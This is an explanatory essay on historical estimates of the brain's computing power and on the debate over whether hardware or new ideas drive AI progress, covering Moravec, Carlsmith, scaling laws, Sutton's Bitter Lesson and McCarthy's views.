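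The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 spikes a second. Sandberg's 10¹⁴ links roughly match the number of synapses in the brain, so each link should carry spikes at close to the average firing rate of one neuron. Carlsmith put that rate at 0.1 to 1 spike a second, mainly because spikes use so much energy. He cites a 2003 calculation that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At Carlsmith's rates, Sandberg's method gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, which is no higher than Moravec's estimate.

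Moravec objected to any estimate based on counting spikes, because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful computation, depending on how the parts fit together. In his words, "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." This is also a good argument against his own 1974 estimate.

Carlsmith illustrates how large the error can be with Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The chip actually does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less.

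AI Impacts also counted spikes, but to measure the brain's communication. The group multiplied 180 trillion to 320 trillion synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). It argued that communication is much easier to estimate than computation, because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, while nobody knows in detail what the brain's operations are. The record-holding supercomputer of 2014 reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, which is within this range.

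The comparison isn't exact. Points in the benchmark's graphs have 32 connections on average, while neurons have thousands. AI Impacts also left out all communication inside neurons and assumed that a spike carries about as much information as one step along an edge.

### Kurzweil's figure and the cost of simulating a brain

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil scaled up from parts of the brain, as Moravec had. He estimated 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain from a program that locates sounds, which he compared with about 0.1% of the brain. He estimated 10¹⁵ from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region important for movement. Grace (2015) notes that Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as enough for "functional emulation of human intelligence."

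Kurzweil gave a much higher figure, 10¹⁹, for simulating a particular person's personality. He assumed that each of 10¹⁴ connections could act once every five milliseconds, the time he thought a connection takes to reset, and allowed 1,000 calculations each time. He was therefore counting the most signals the brain could send, and the usual number is probably far smaller.

In 2008, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, meaning to reproduce its activity from a detailed scan. Their estimates depended on how much of the biology the emulation has to include. Modelling the average activity of groups of neurons might take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Modelling the spikes of individual neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and modelling the electrical behaviour within each neuron would take 10²². Including each neuron's chemistry would raise this to 10²⁵, and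 following the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10⁴³.

Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation thought the right level of detail for an emulation was somewhere between neurons' spikes and the brain's chemistry. They were emulation specialists, not a representative group, yet the computing power required varies by a factor of 10 million across their range. Grace calculated that, at 2015 prices, hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would cost about $3 an hour, and hardware to simulate a brain down to its chemistry about $1 trillion an hour.

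Some evidence supports the higher estimates. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which by Carlsmith's calculation takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Giving every neuron in the brain such a network would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. However, the researchers thought a smaller network would probably be enough, and a neuron may be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to how much useful work it does.

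A lack of computing power isn't what currently stops people from simulating brains. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software.

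Carlsmith's main method was to add up the work of the brain's parts. He started with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second in total. The simplest model of a spike needs one operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. He allowed up to 100 operations, to cover the changing shape of the electrical response and the way synapses adjust as the brain learns. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires takes about the same amount again, and he thought the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, would add little.

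This range could easily be too low, because Carlsmith counted only the work done when a spike arrives. If a simulation has to update every synapse every millisecond, it needs at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The range could also be far too high, because the brain often uses large groups of unreliable neurons to represent a single quantity, which a computer could store as one number. Counting transistors overestimates a V100's computing power for the same reason.

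The second method scales up from one part of the brain, as Moravec did. Carlsmith scaled up from the retina and also from the visual cortex, using the image classifier as a partial substitute for the cortex. He had to guess what share of the visual cortex's work the classifier does and how much larger it would have to be to see as well as a person, and he admitted that he had pulled one of these guesses "out of thin air". His estimates ranged from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

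The third method uses physics to estimate an upper limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so at body temperature it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If one FLOP is enough to replace what the brain does each time it erases a bit, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. This isn't a strict limit, because in theory a brain could compute without erasing much. In practice the brain seems to be far below it, since a single spike in the cortex uses at least 10 billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

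The fourth method is to estimate the brain's computation from its communication. Comparing rough figures for how fast data moves in the brain and in a V100 suggests that the brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts multiplied its TEPS estimate for the brain by the typical ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS in eight supercomputers and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by at least a factor of 100, and designers of AI chips have since changed the balance between arithmetic and communication, so there is no obvious ratio to use. Carlsmith put little weight on either estimate.

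He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. He called these numbers very loose and warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates.

### Estimates since 2020

Several later papers draw on Carlsmith's figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explains why the brain's messy, noisy operations are hard to convert into FLOPs, then adopts his 10¹⁵. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁶ on the grounds that the brain is very efficient, and allows for an error of a factor of 100 either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and uses 10¹⁶, but only as a convenient unit, since the question has "no canonical answer".

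*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's computing power at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. These figures follow if 86 billion neurons each fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second and each spike takes 1,000 to 10,000 operations. That firing rate is the physical maximum for the cells, which no brain could sustain, and is at least 1,000 times Carlsmith's average. With one spike per neuron per second, the same formula gives about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The paper's second method, based on how much the brain can store, gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸.

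### What the numbers mean

| Estimate | Main assumption | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching in brains is comparable to switching in circuits | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1988 | The brain is like the retina, neuron for neuron | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | The brain is like the retina, volume for volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 100 spikes a second on each link, one instruction per spike | 10¹⁶ |
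| Kurzweil, 2005 | Programs that replace parts of the brain can be scaled up | 10¹⁶ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | A simulation must include spikes, or electrical detail, or chemistry | 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ |
| AI Impacts | A spike crossing a synapse is one traversed edge | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ (TEPS) |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | All four of his methods, weighed together | 10¹⁵ is probably enough |

The difference in units matters little on such a scale. Grace converted Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, based on how the two ratings compare in real computers.

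The kind of match matters much more. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures are for simulating brain tissue, which could in principle work even if nobody understood how the brain thinks. Moravec's 1998 figure is for efficient programs that do what the brain does, and it assumes somebody knows how to write them. Estimates of 10¹⁴ and 10²² could both be correct because they are for different tasks.

Matching a brain also takes memory. An H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, 989 trillion FLOP/s, is close to Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵. But if each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, as Moravec assumed, it would take 1,250 of these chips to hold the contents of one brain. Moravec was encouraged that his estimates for the brain, 100 million megabytes and 100 million MIPS, fit his rule of one megabyte per MIPS. That rule reflects what people wanted from their computers, so the agreement is weak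 evidence about brains.

A program might need less computing power than any of these figures. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when one already crosses the river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Although Moravec described his ratings as the "smallest universal computer needed to mimic" a brain or an animal, he based them on the vision programs of his time. A way to detect an edge in 10 instructions instead of 100 would have cut his estimate for the brain tenfold.

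McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough was about this minimum, so estimates of this kind can't refute it. Refuting it would require showing that the brain's methods are close to the best possible. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith on the report, expected this to be true of at least some tasks that use most of the brain's resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea.

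## The case that computing power sets the pace

Moravec's figure for the brain was one step in a longer argument about when machines would match people. In his 1998 paper and the discussion that followed it, the argument went roughly like this:

1. AI programs got better at vision, speech and reading as researchers got faster machines.
2. From 1960 to 1990 most AI programs had only about 1 MIPS, which is why AI made so little progress.
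3. Chess programs had much faster machines during those years, and they improved enormously.
4. In the 2020s, a computer as powerful as the brain will cost about $1,000.
5. Researchers will then find the right programs by trial and error, as evolution did.

Without the claim about trial and error, the others would only give a date for the hardware.

### A ladder of abilities

Moravec summed up thirty years of computer vision by listing what a program could do in real time at each speed.

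| Speed | What a vision program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow a complicated grey patch, as cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow something less predictable, such as a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene |

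Programs for reading text and recognising speech also improved as computers became faster. Good programs for reading printed text appeared in the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces came once computers had passed 100 MIPS. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognised several thousand spoken words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with special circuits that provided another 100 MIPS.

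Nobody had seen a program work at 10,000 MIPS. Researchers had found objects in clutter on 10-MIPS machines in about an hour, and Moravec calculated how fast a computer would have to be to do it in a few seconds. McCarthy was right that a slow machine could do this task, but it took too long for a robot to use, as Moravec said. The ladder covers a ten-thousandfold increase in speed, and Moravec's figure for the brain, 100 million MIPS, is ten thousand times higher than its top.

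A bigger problem is that the programs changed along with the machines. Moravec noted that the best 1-MIPS programs were hand-crafted, while programs at 100 MIPS had so many settings that machine learning adjusted them better than people could. The new methods may have been practical only because of the faster hardware, but comparing these programs can't show how much the hardware and the methods each contributed.

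Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided these same fields because they seemed limited by speed. Faster hardware would be expected to help in such fields, so their progress is little evidence about AI in general. When Moravec replied that human thought also rests on a vast store of knowledge, Hanson asked whether the link between hardware and progress might fail for acquiring that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly.

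Language models have since picked up a great deal of such knowledge by training on text, which takes enormous amounts of computing. Faster hardware did eventually help with work that had seemed limited by knowledge, but only after researchers found a way to use computing to acquire that knowledge.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that limited hardware slowed AI even while computers improved quickly, because AI researchers didn't get the faster computers. From 1960 to 1990, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

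In the late 1950s, AI laboratories had some of the world's largest computers, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a substantial fraction of 1 MIPS. Funding then shrank, and researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the 1970s, ran at just under 1 MIPS. A $100,000 VAX ran at 1 MIPS in the early 1980s, and so did a $10,000 Sun workstation a few years later. By 1990, the same speed cost $1,000. After that, researchers' machines got faster, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

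In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so the same search at 1 MIPS would have taken almost five years.

The flat line is a little misleading because it shows the speed of each computer, not each researcher's share of it. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated that sharing a large AI computer left each user with about a tenth of its power. A researcher who later got their own workstation might therefore have had ten times as much computing power as before, which is still a tiny gain compared with a hundred-thousandfold increase.

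The same essay also lists real progress on slow machines. A program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could do algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those fields, and other programs could understand simple English sentences or spoken commands. Moravec later wrote that AI "marked time" in this period, which seems too harsh a description of work like this. It fits vision and common sense better, the areas he already considered most disappointing in the 1970s.

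Hanson asked whose computer sets the pace in Moravec's argument. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, funders could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the fastest machine that any AI researcher has, Moravec needed to show how fast that machine was.

Moravec replied that hardly anyone in AI had a faster machine. The field couldn't have bought and run a serious supercomputer even by pooling decades of funding, and most supercomputers were in laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or broke codes. Robotics groups tried to build cheap special-purpose machines for vision, but these usually took about five years to get working, and by then ordinary computers had caught up.

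On firing researchers, Moravec calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would have made their computers 100 times as powerful, putting them about seven years ahead. However, he thought the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson correctly pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the plan would still speed up progress, because the remaining sites would still have 10 times as much computing power. Moravec could avoid this conclusion only by granting that the number of researchers matters too.

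Another commenter, the neural network researcher Włodzisław Duch, brought up Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had emphasised how many logical inferences its computers would make each second. "Not much came out of it", he wrote. Moravec answered that a mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a person's, yet nobody expects a mouse to achieve human intelligence, and AI's computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This reasonably explains why early AI did not reach human level, but it also makes his view hard to test, because he could blame any failure on a lack of power until computers were as powerful as the brain.

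### Chess as the exception

Computer chess is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in Moravec's argument. Chess programs developed over the same decades as the rest of AI but ran on more powerful computers, because manufacturers lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. In March 1977, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as earlier chess machines. By 1997, chess computers could examine ten million times as many lines of play as the first programs, and one of them had beaten the world champion.

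Chess had advantages besides hardware. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, wrote that its prestige also attracted talented programmers and machine designers. Chess has exact rules, so a program can test its moves without knowing anything about the world. Moravec named oil exploration and intelligence gathering as other fields that kept access to the largest computers, but much of that work was secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had advanced as chess had.

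### Moravec's dates

Some later writers say that Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010. His own texts give many dates, mostly for when hardware would be available at a particular price.

| When he made the forecast | Machine as powerful as the brain | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974, as he recalled in 2004 | A million linked processors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1976 | A $1 million system | About 1986 |
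| Late 1970s, as he recalled in 2004 | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1988, in *Mind Children* | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988, as he recalled in 2004 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | The largest supercomputers | About 2008 |
| 1998 | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |
| 2009, as Grace quotes him | A home computer | 2029 to 2039 |

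The 2010 claim probably comes from the supercomputer forecast in *Mind Children*. The hardware could exist without human-level AI, and in a 1998 paper Moravec doubted that anyone would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do. In the discussion of that paper, he expected robots to have roughly lizard-level abilities by 2010, and wrote that he was working patiently "towards AI around 2020".

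The dates he first predicted were much too early. In 1976 he expected $1 million to buy about a trillion operations a second within ten years. At the end of 1996, ASCI Red became the first supercomputer to reach a trillion floating-point operations a second, and it cost tens of millions of dollars.

His later dates were much more accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 100 trillion FLOP/s in 2005, about three years early. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card that went on sale in September 2018 for $1,000 to $1,200, had a peak rate of a little over 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The first consumer card to reach that rate with 32-bit numbers was Nvidia's $2,000 RTX 5090, released in January 2025. That speed therefore became available for around $1,000 roughly when Moravec expected, but the memory did not. He thought a brain-scale machine would need 100 million megabytes,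 and both cards have thousands of times less.

Grace disputed the $1,000 threshold. A $1,000 computer that works 40 hours a week for three years costs about 16 cents an hour, far less than a person. She thought someone would build a human-level machine by the time it cost about $1 million, more than a decade before the price fell to $1,000. By her figures, renting enough hardware to match Moravec's estimate became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. She wrote in 2015 that if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution."

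AI was well short of human level when computing reached each of these thresholds. In 2005 driverless cars finished a 132-mile desert race for the first time. In 2018 programs could beat the best Go players, label photographs and translate ordinary text, but none could take over a typical office job. Cheap brain-scale computing didn't bring human-level AI immediately, but it could still lead to it after a delay of some years while researchers find the right programs.

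AI has advanced very rapidly since 2018, but with far larger computers than Moravec had in mind. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train (discussed in backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026). A computer doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 30,000 years to do 10²⁶. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's own power, but even one of those would take about 32 years.

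David Villa, one of Moravec's readers in 1998, came closer than Moravec to what happened. He asked why nobody would spend $20 million or more on a human-level machine, if only because slightly more money might produce a superhuman one that could help design its successors. Moravec answered that a human-level machine would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people thought it would pay off. AI companies now routinely spend that much, so budgets have mattered much more than his argument assumed, and the price of a personal computer has mattered much less.

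### Would trial and error find the programs?

Moravec expected the software to follow because evolution had already produced intelligence without understanding it. In 1976 he pointed out that octopuses and birds had evolved impressive mental abilities separately from mammals, which suggested that intelligence was easier to build than people assumed. In 1998 he estimated that evolution had needed at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including failures. Each successful step was small and gave the animal some advantage, so he thought engineers could follow a similar path, occasionally looking at the biological answers.

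Evolution tried at most 10¹⁸ animals, but copying that process could still take too much computing power. Moravec rated a housefly at about 100 MIPS. At that rate, simulating one day in the life of 10¹⁸ houseflies would take almost 10³¹ operations, nearly 100,000 times the 10²⁶ in Anthropic's figure. Copying the process would be practical only if engineers needed far fewer trials than evolution did. They probably would, since they can choose what to try and evolution can't, but nobody knows how many fewer.

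The evidence from evolution is also subject to a selection effect. Only planets where intelligent life has evolved can have observers like us, so the fact that it evolved here is weak evidence that it evolves easily. Octopuses and crows support Moravec's argument somewhat, because people could have existed without them, but neither has reached the human-level intelligence he needed to explain.

### The Bitter Lesson

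Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, made a more general argument that doesn't require estimating the brain's computing power. Sutton (2019) wrote in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that uses much more computing overtakes these programs. He thought researchers made this mistake because they treated computing power as fixed. That's nearly true during a single project, when adding knowledge may be the only way to do better, but computing becomes vastly cheaper over a slightly longer period.

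His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation. Go programmers spent years trying to avoid large searches by using special features of the game. Those efforts proved irrelevant or worse once programs could search effectively on a large scale and learn by playing against themselves.

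Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing power they get. His claim is partly about ideas, because faster chips do little for a program made of hand-written rules, and somebody first has to invent a method that can use them. Unlike Moravec, Sutton gave no date for human-level AI. He predicted which kind of research will succeed, and someone could agree with him without having an opinion on the date.

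The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that this only moved the human effort elsewhere. Convolutional networks had succeeded at labelling images, but people had built into them the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Making a network learn this for itself would multiply the cost of training many times over. People also designed each network, chose how to train it and labelled millions of images. He considered this work "just as much building knowledge in" as writing it into the program.

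Brooks added that children can learn from a few examples what a network learns from millions, and that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. He also warned that chips were improving more slowly and that training already cost too much for universities. He thought researchers should compare methods by everything they require, including human ingenuity and energy.

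Later results partly support both men. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a network with much less built-in knowledge of images could outperform convolutional networks after training on 300 million images, but it did worse with only about a million. Sutton was right about which approach would win with enough computing, and Brooks was right that it would be expensive. Language models weaken Brooks's point about labels, because they learn mostly from ordinary, unlabelled text.

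Computing power for AI has kept growing despite slower chip progress, because companies have bought far more chips. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or a little over threefold a year. But only very large companies can afford that growth, as Brooks had complained.

### Scaling laws

Sutton's evidence is a series of historical examples, which don't show how much improvement to expect from a given increase in computing power. Neural scaling laws estimate this for one kind of improvement, a reduction in a network's error. They are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate the error to the resources used to train the network.

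A language model's error is how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then does the same for every token in a large body of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 25% the loss would be 1.39.

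In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power of training compute:

loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

The constant depends on the text and the units. Doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a fall of about 3.4%. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The formula applies when developers increase model size and the amount of text in suitable proportions.

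The gains are small but regular, which makes them useful for planning. A developer can fit the curve to small models and predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still described loss as an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

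This simple formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it would take the loss toward zero. No model can predict text perfectly, since a writer could often have chosen a different next word. When OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss, it therefore added a constant to the formula for the part that no amount of compute can remove.

Public evidence on newer models is harder to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra and Denain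 found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Raschka took these figures as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but he wished OpenAI had plotted loss against training compute instead of dates. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can use the loss figures to check the scaling law. The slow period doesn't show that the law stopped holding, because OpenAI may not have been scaling up. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI put its effort into later stages of training on a smaller model. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a forum commenter, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and extra compute at once. If so, the sudden fall in loss came from better methods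 as well as more compute.

The measurements have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI split text into tokens differently for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the scores. He still thinks the recent improvement is probably real. He also points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which this kind of loss does not measure.

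If the 2020 exponent applied to OpenAI's test, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 through compute alone would take about 37 times as much compute. The true figure could be quite different, because the models use newer methods and the test consists of code.

A scaling law also gives no date for human-level AI unless someone knows what a model can do at each level of loss. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values on OpenAI's chart.

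The blog *just a tourist* points out that steady progress along such a curve requires exponential growth in compute. If compute grows fourfold to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then with an exponent of 0.05 the loss falls by about 7% a year and would take roughly nine or ten years to halve.

Not every leading model follows this trend. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If that figure grew fourfold a year, the largest training runs of early 2026 would use more than 10²⁷. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that, including some that were among the world's most capable at release.

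## The case that ideas set the pace

Better methods and data probably explain much of why some of Anthropic's 2026 models were among the world's best with so little training compute. Supporters of the algorithm-centred view think the same has been true since AI began, and that progress has depended mainly on people working out what to do with the computers.

The claim is as old as the term "artificial intelligence", which first appeared in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), written for a 1956 summer workshop. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues acknowledged that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity"; it was that nobody could write programs that made full use of the machines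 they had.

### McCarthy's argument

McCarthy started from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that an ordinary programmable computer can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough memory and time. A computer would therefore need the right program to think at all, and its speed would affect only how fast it thought.

McCarthy also argued that speed often can't make up for a bad method. The simplest chess program tries every sequence of moves to the end of the game. In 1974 he wrote that this program would not finish before the stars cooled, even if every atom in the visible galaxies were a computer. Real programs use tricks such as alpha-beta, which skips a line of play as soon as it is clear that the opponent would never allow it. McCarthy said this could reduce a million positions to a thousand without losing any information.

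McCarthy called the methods that programs lacked "intellectual mechanisms". In 2007 he gave an example from Go. People divide the board into areas, analyse each one, and consider how they affect each other. They do this in chess too, but chess programs considered the position as a whole and compensated with enormous calculation. He thought that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to match a person, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently.

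If human-level AI requires understanding that researchers lack, nobody can say when they will gain it. The memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975), from McCarthy's files, compares the difficulty to that of designing an artificial animal that would breed true. McCarthy had estimated in 1972 that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years, because researchers had not identified the main problems. He gave the same range in 2004, despite 32 years of research and much faster computers. Moravec remembered him joking that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

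The missing ideas could be simple and still take a very long time to find. In a recorded talk, McCarthy pointed out that Leibniz invented binary numbers but not the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole worked out about 150 years later. He blamed the delay on people's poor ability to observe their own thinking.

His rule about heavy computation assumes that every task people do well has a method that needs less computation, which may not be true of some tasks. Mathematicians have proved that sorting a list by comparing its items takes a certain minimum number of comparisons, but nobody has a similar proof for playing Go or understanding a sentence. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, the brain itself may do the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

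A bigger problem is that people may be able to build intelligence without understanding it. McCarthy granted in his 2004 slides that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human level without anyone understanding how, but he did not expect it soon. He asked whether the next factor of 1,000 in computer speed, more facts of the same kind or bigger neural networks would be enough, and answered "No."

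He was right that faster computers alone wouldn't produce human-level AI. The fastest supercomputer did about 36 trillion FLOP/s when he gave the talk and about 34 quadrillion in 2013, almost a thousand times as much, and AI in 2013 was nowhere near human level. But bigger neural networks have done much better than he expected. In 2007 he wrote that programs didn't understand language well enough to learn much by reading, but language models now get most of their knowledge from text. Their developers still can't explain in any detail how the models do this.

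### Knowledge and the Fifth Generation

Some researchers thought AI lacked knowledge. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, describes a faction who argued that a machine needs something to think about, so the first job was to write down human knowledge in a form computers could use.

MYCIN, a program from 1974, illustrates their argument. It used rules from medical experts to diagnose blood infections and suggest treatments, and McCarthy wrote that it did better than practising doctors if its users respected its limits. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, hospitals, death or the passing of time. A computer a thousand times as fast would have produced the same diagnoses sooner, but it would not have added any of the missing knowledge.

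This view suggests forecasting by estimating how many facts a program needs and how fast people can enter them. The Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, tried to give a program common sense this way, and its staff entered tens of millions of facts and rules over about four decades. McCarthy thought the result was "large but spotty". He wanted better ways to represent and reason about knowledge. *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, his 1998 lecture, lists these among the problems still separating programs from people. The knowledge faction was right that programs lacked important knowledge, but language models got far more of it from ordinary text than people typed into Cyc.

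Włodzisław Duch uses Japan's Fifth Generation project as an example against Moravec. The project tested one theory of how to use knowledge. The Japanese government launched it in 1982 and spent about ¥57 billion, or $320 million, over twelve years. A program for its machines was a set of logical statements, and running the program meant proving something from them. The engineers measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), where an inference is one application of a rule, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because all men are. They wanted 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, at a time when a typical workstation ran at about 100,000.

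A LIPS rating measures thinking speed only if thinking consists mainly of logical inference. The project produced five working parallel computers, a theorem prover and a program for legal reasoning, but no general intelligence. In his exchange with Moravec, Duch called speed "just one necessary condition" and said the right structure was another. He thought speed would not solve problems such as representing time and space or giving programs common sense.

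The example is weaker evidence than it looks. An inference took very roughly 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so even a billion LIPS would have been 10¹¹ to 10¹² instructions a second, 100 to 1,000 times below Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain. On his view, the project had too little computing power to succeed. Ordinary workstations also caught up with its special hardware, and the programming language its engineers chose lacked many of the advantages of logic. The project is good evidence against the idea that a fast machine makes up for a poor theory, but Moravec didn't hold that idea.

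### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil had predicted that machines would surpass all human abilities around 2045, an event he called the singularity. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disagreed in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that running existing software faster would not be enough. Smarter software would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and "truly significant conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted". They also described a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress.

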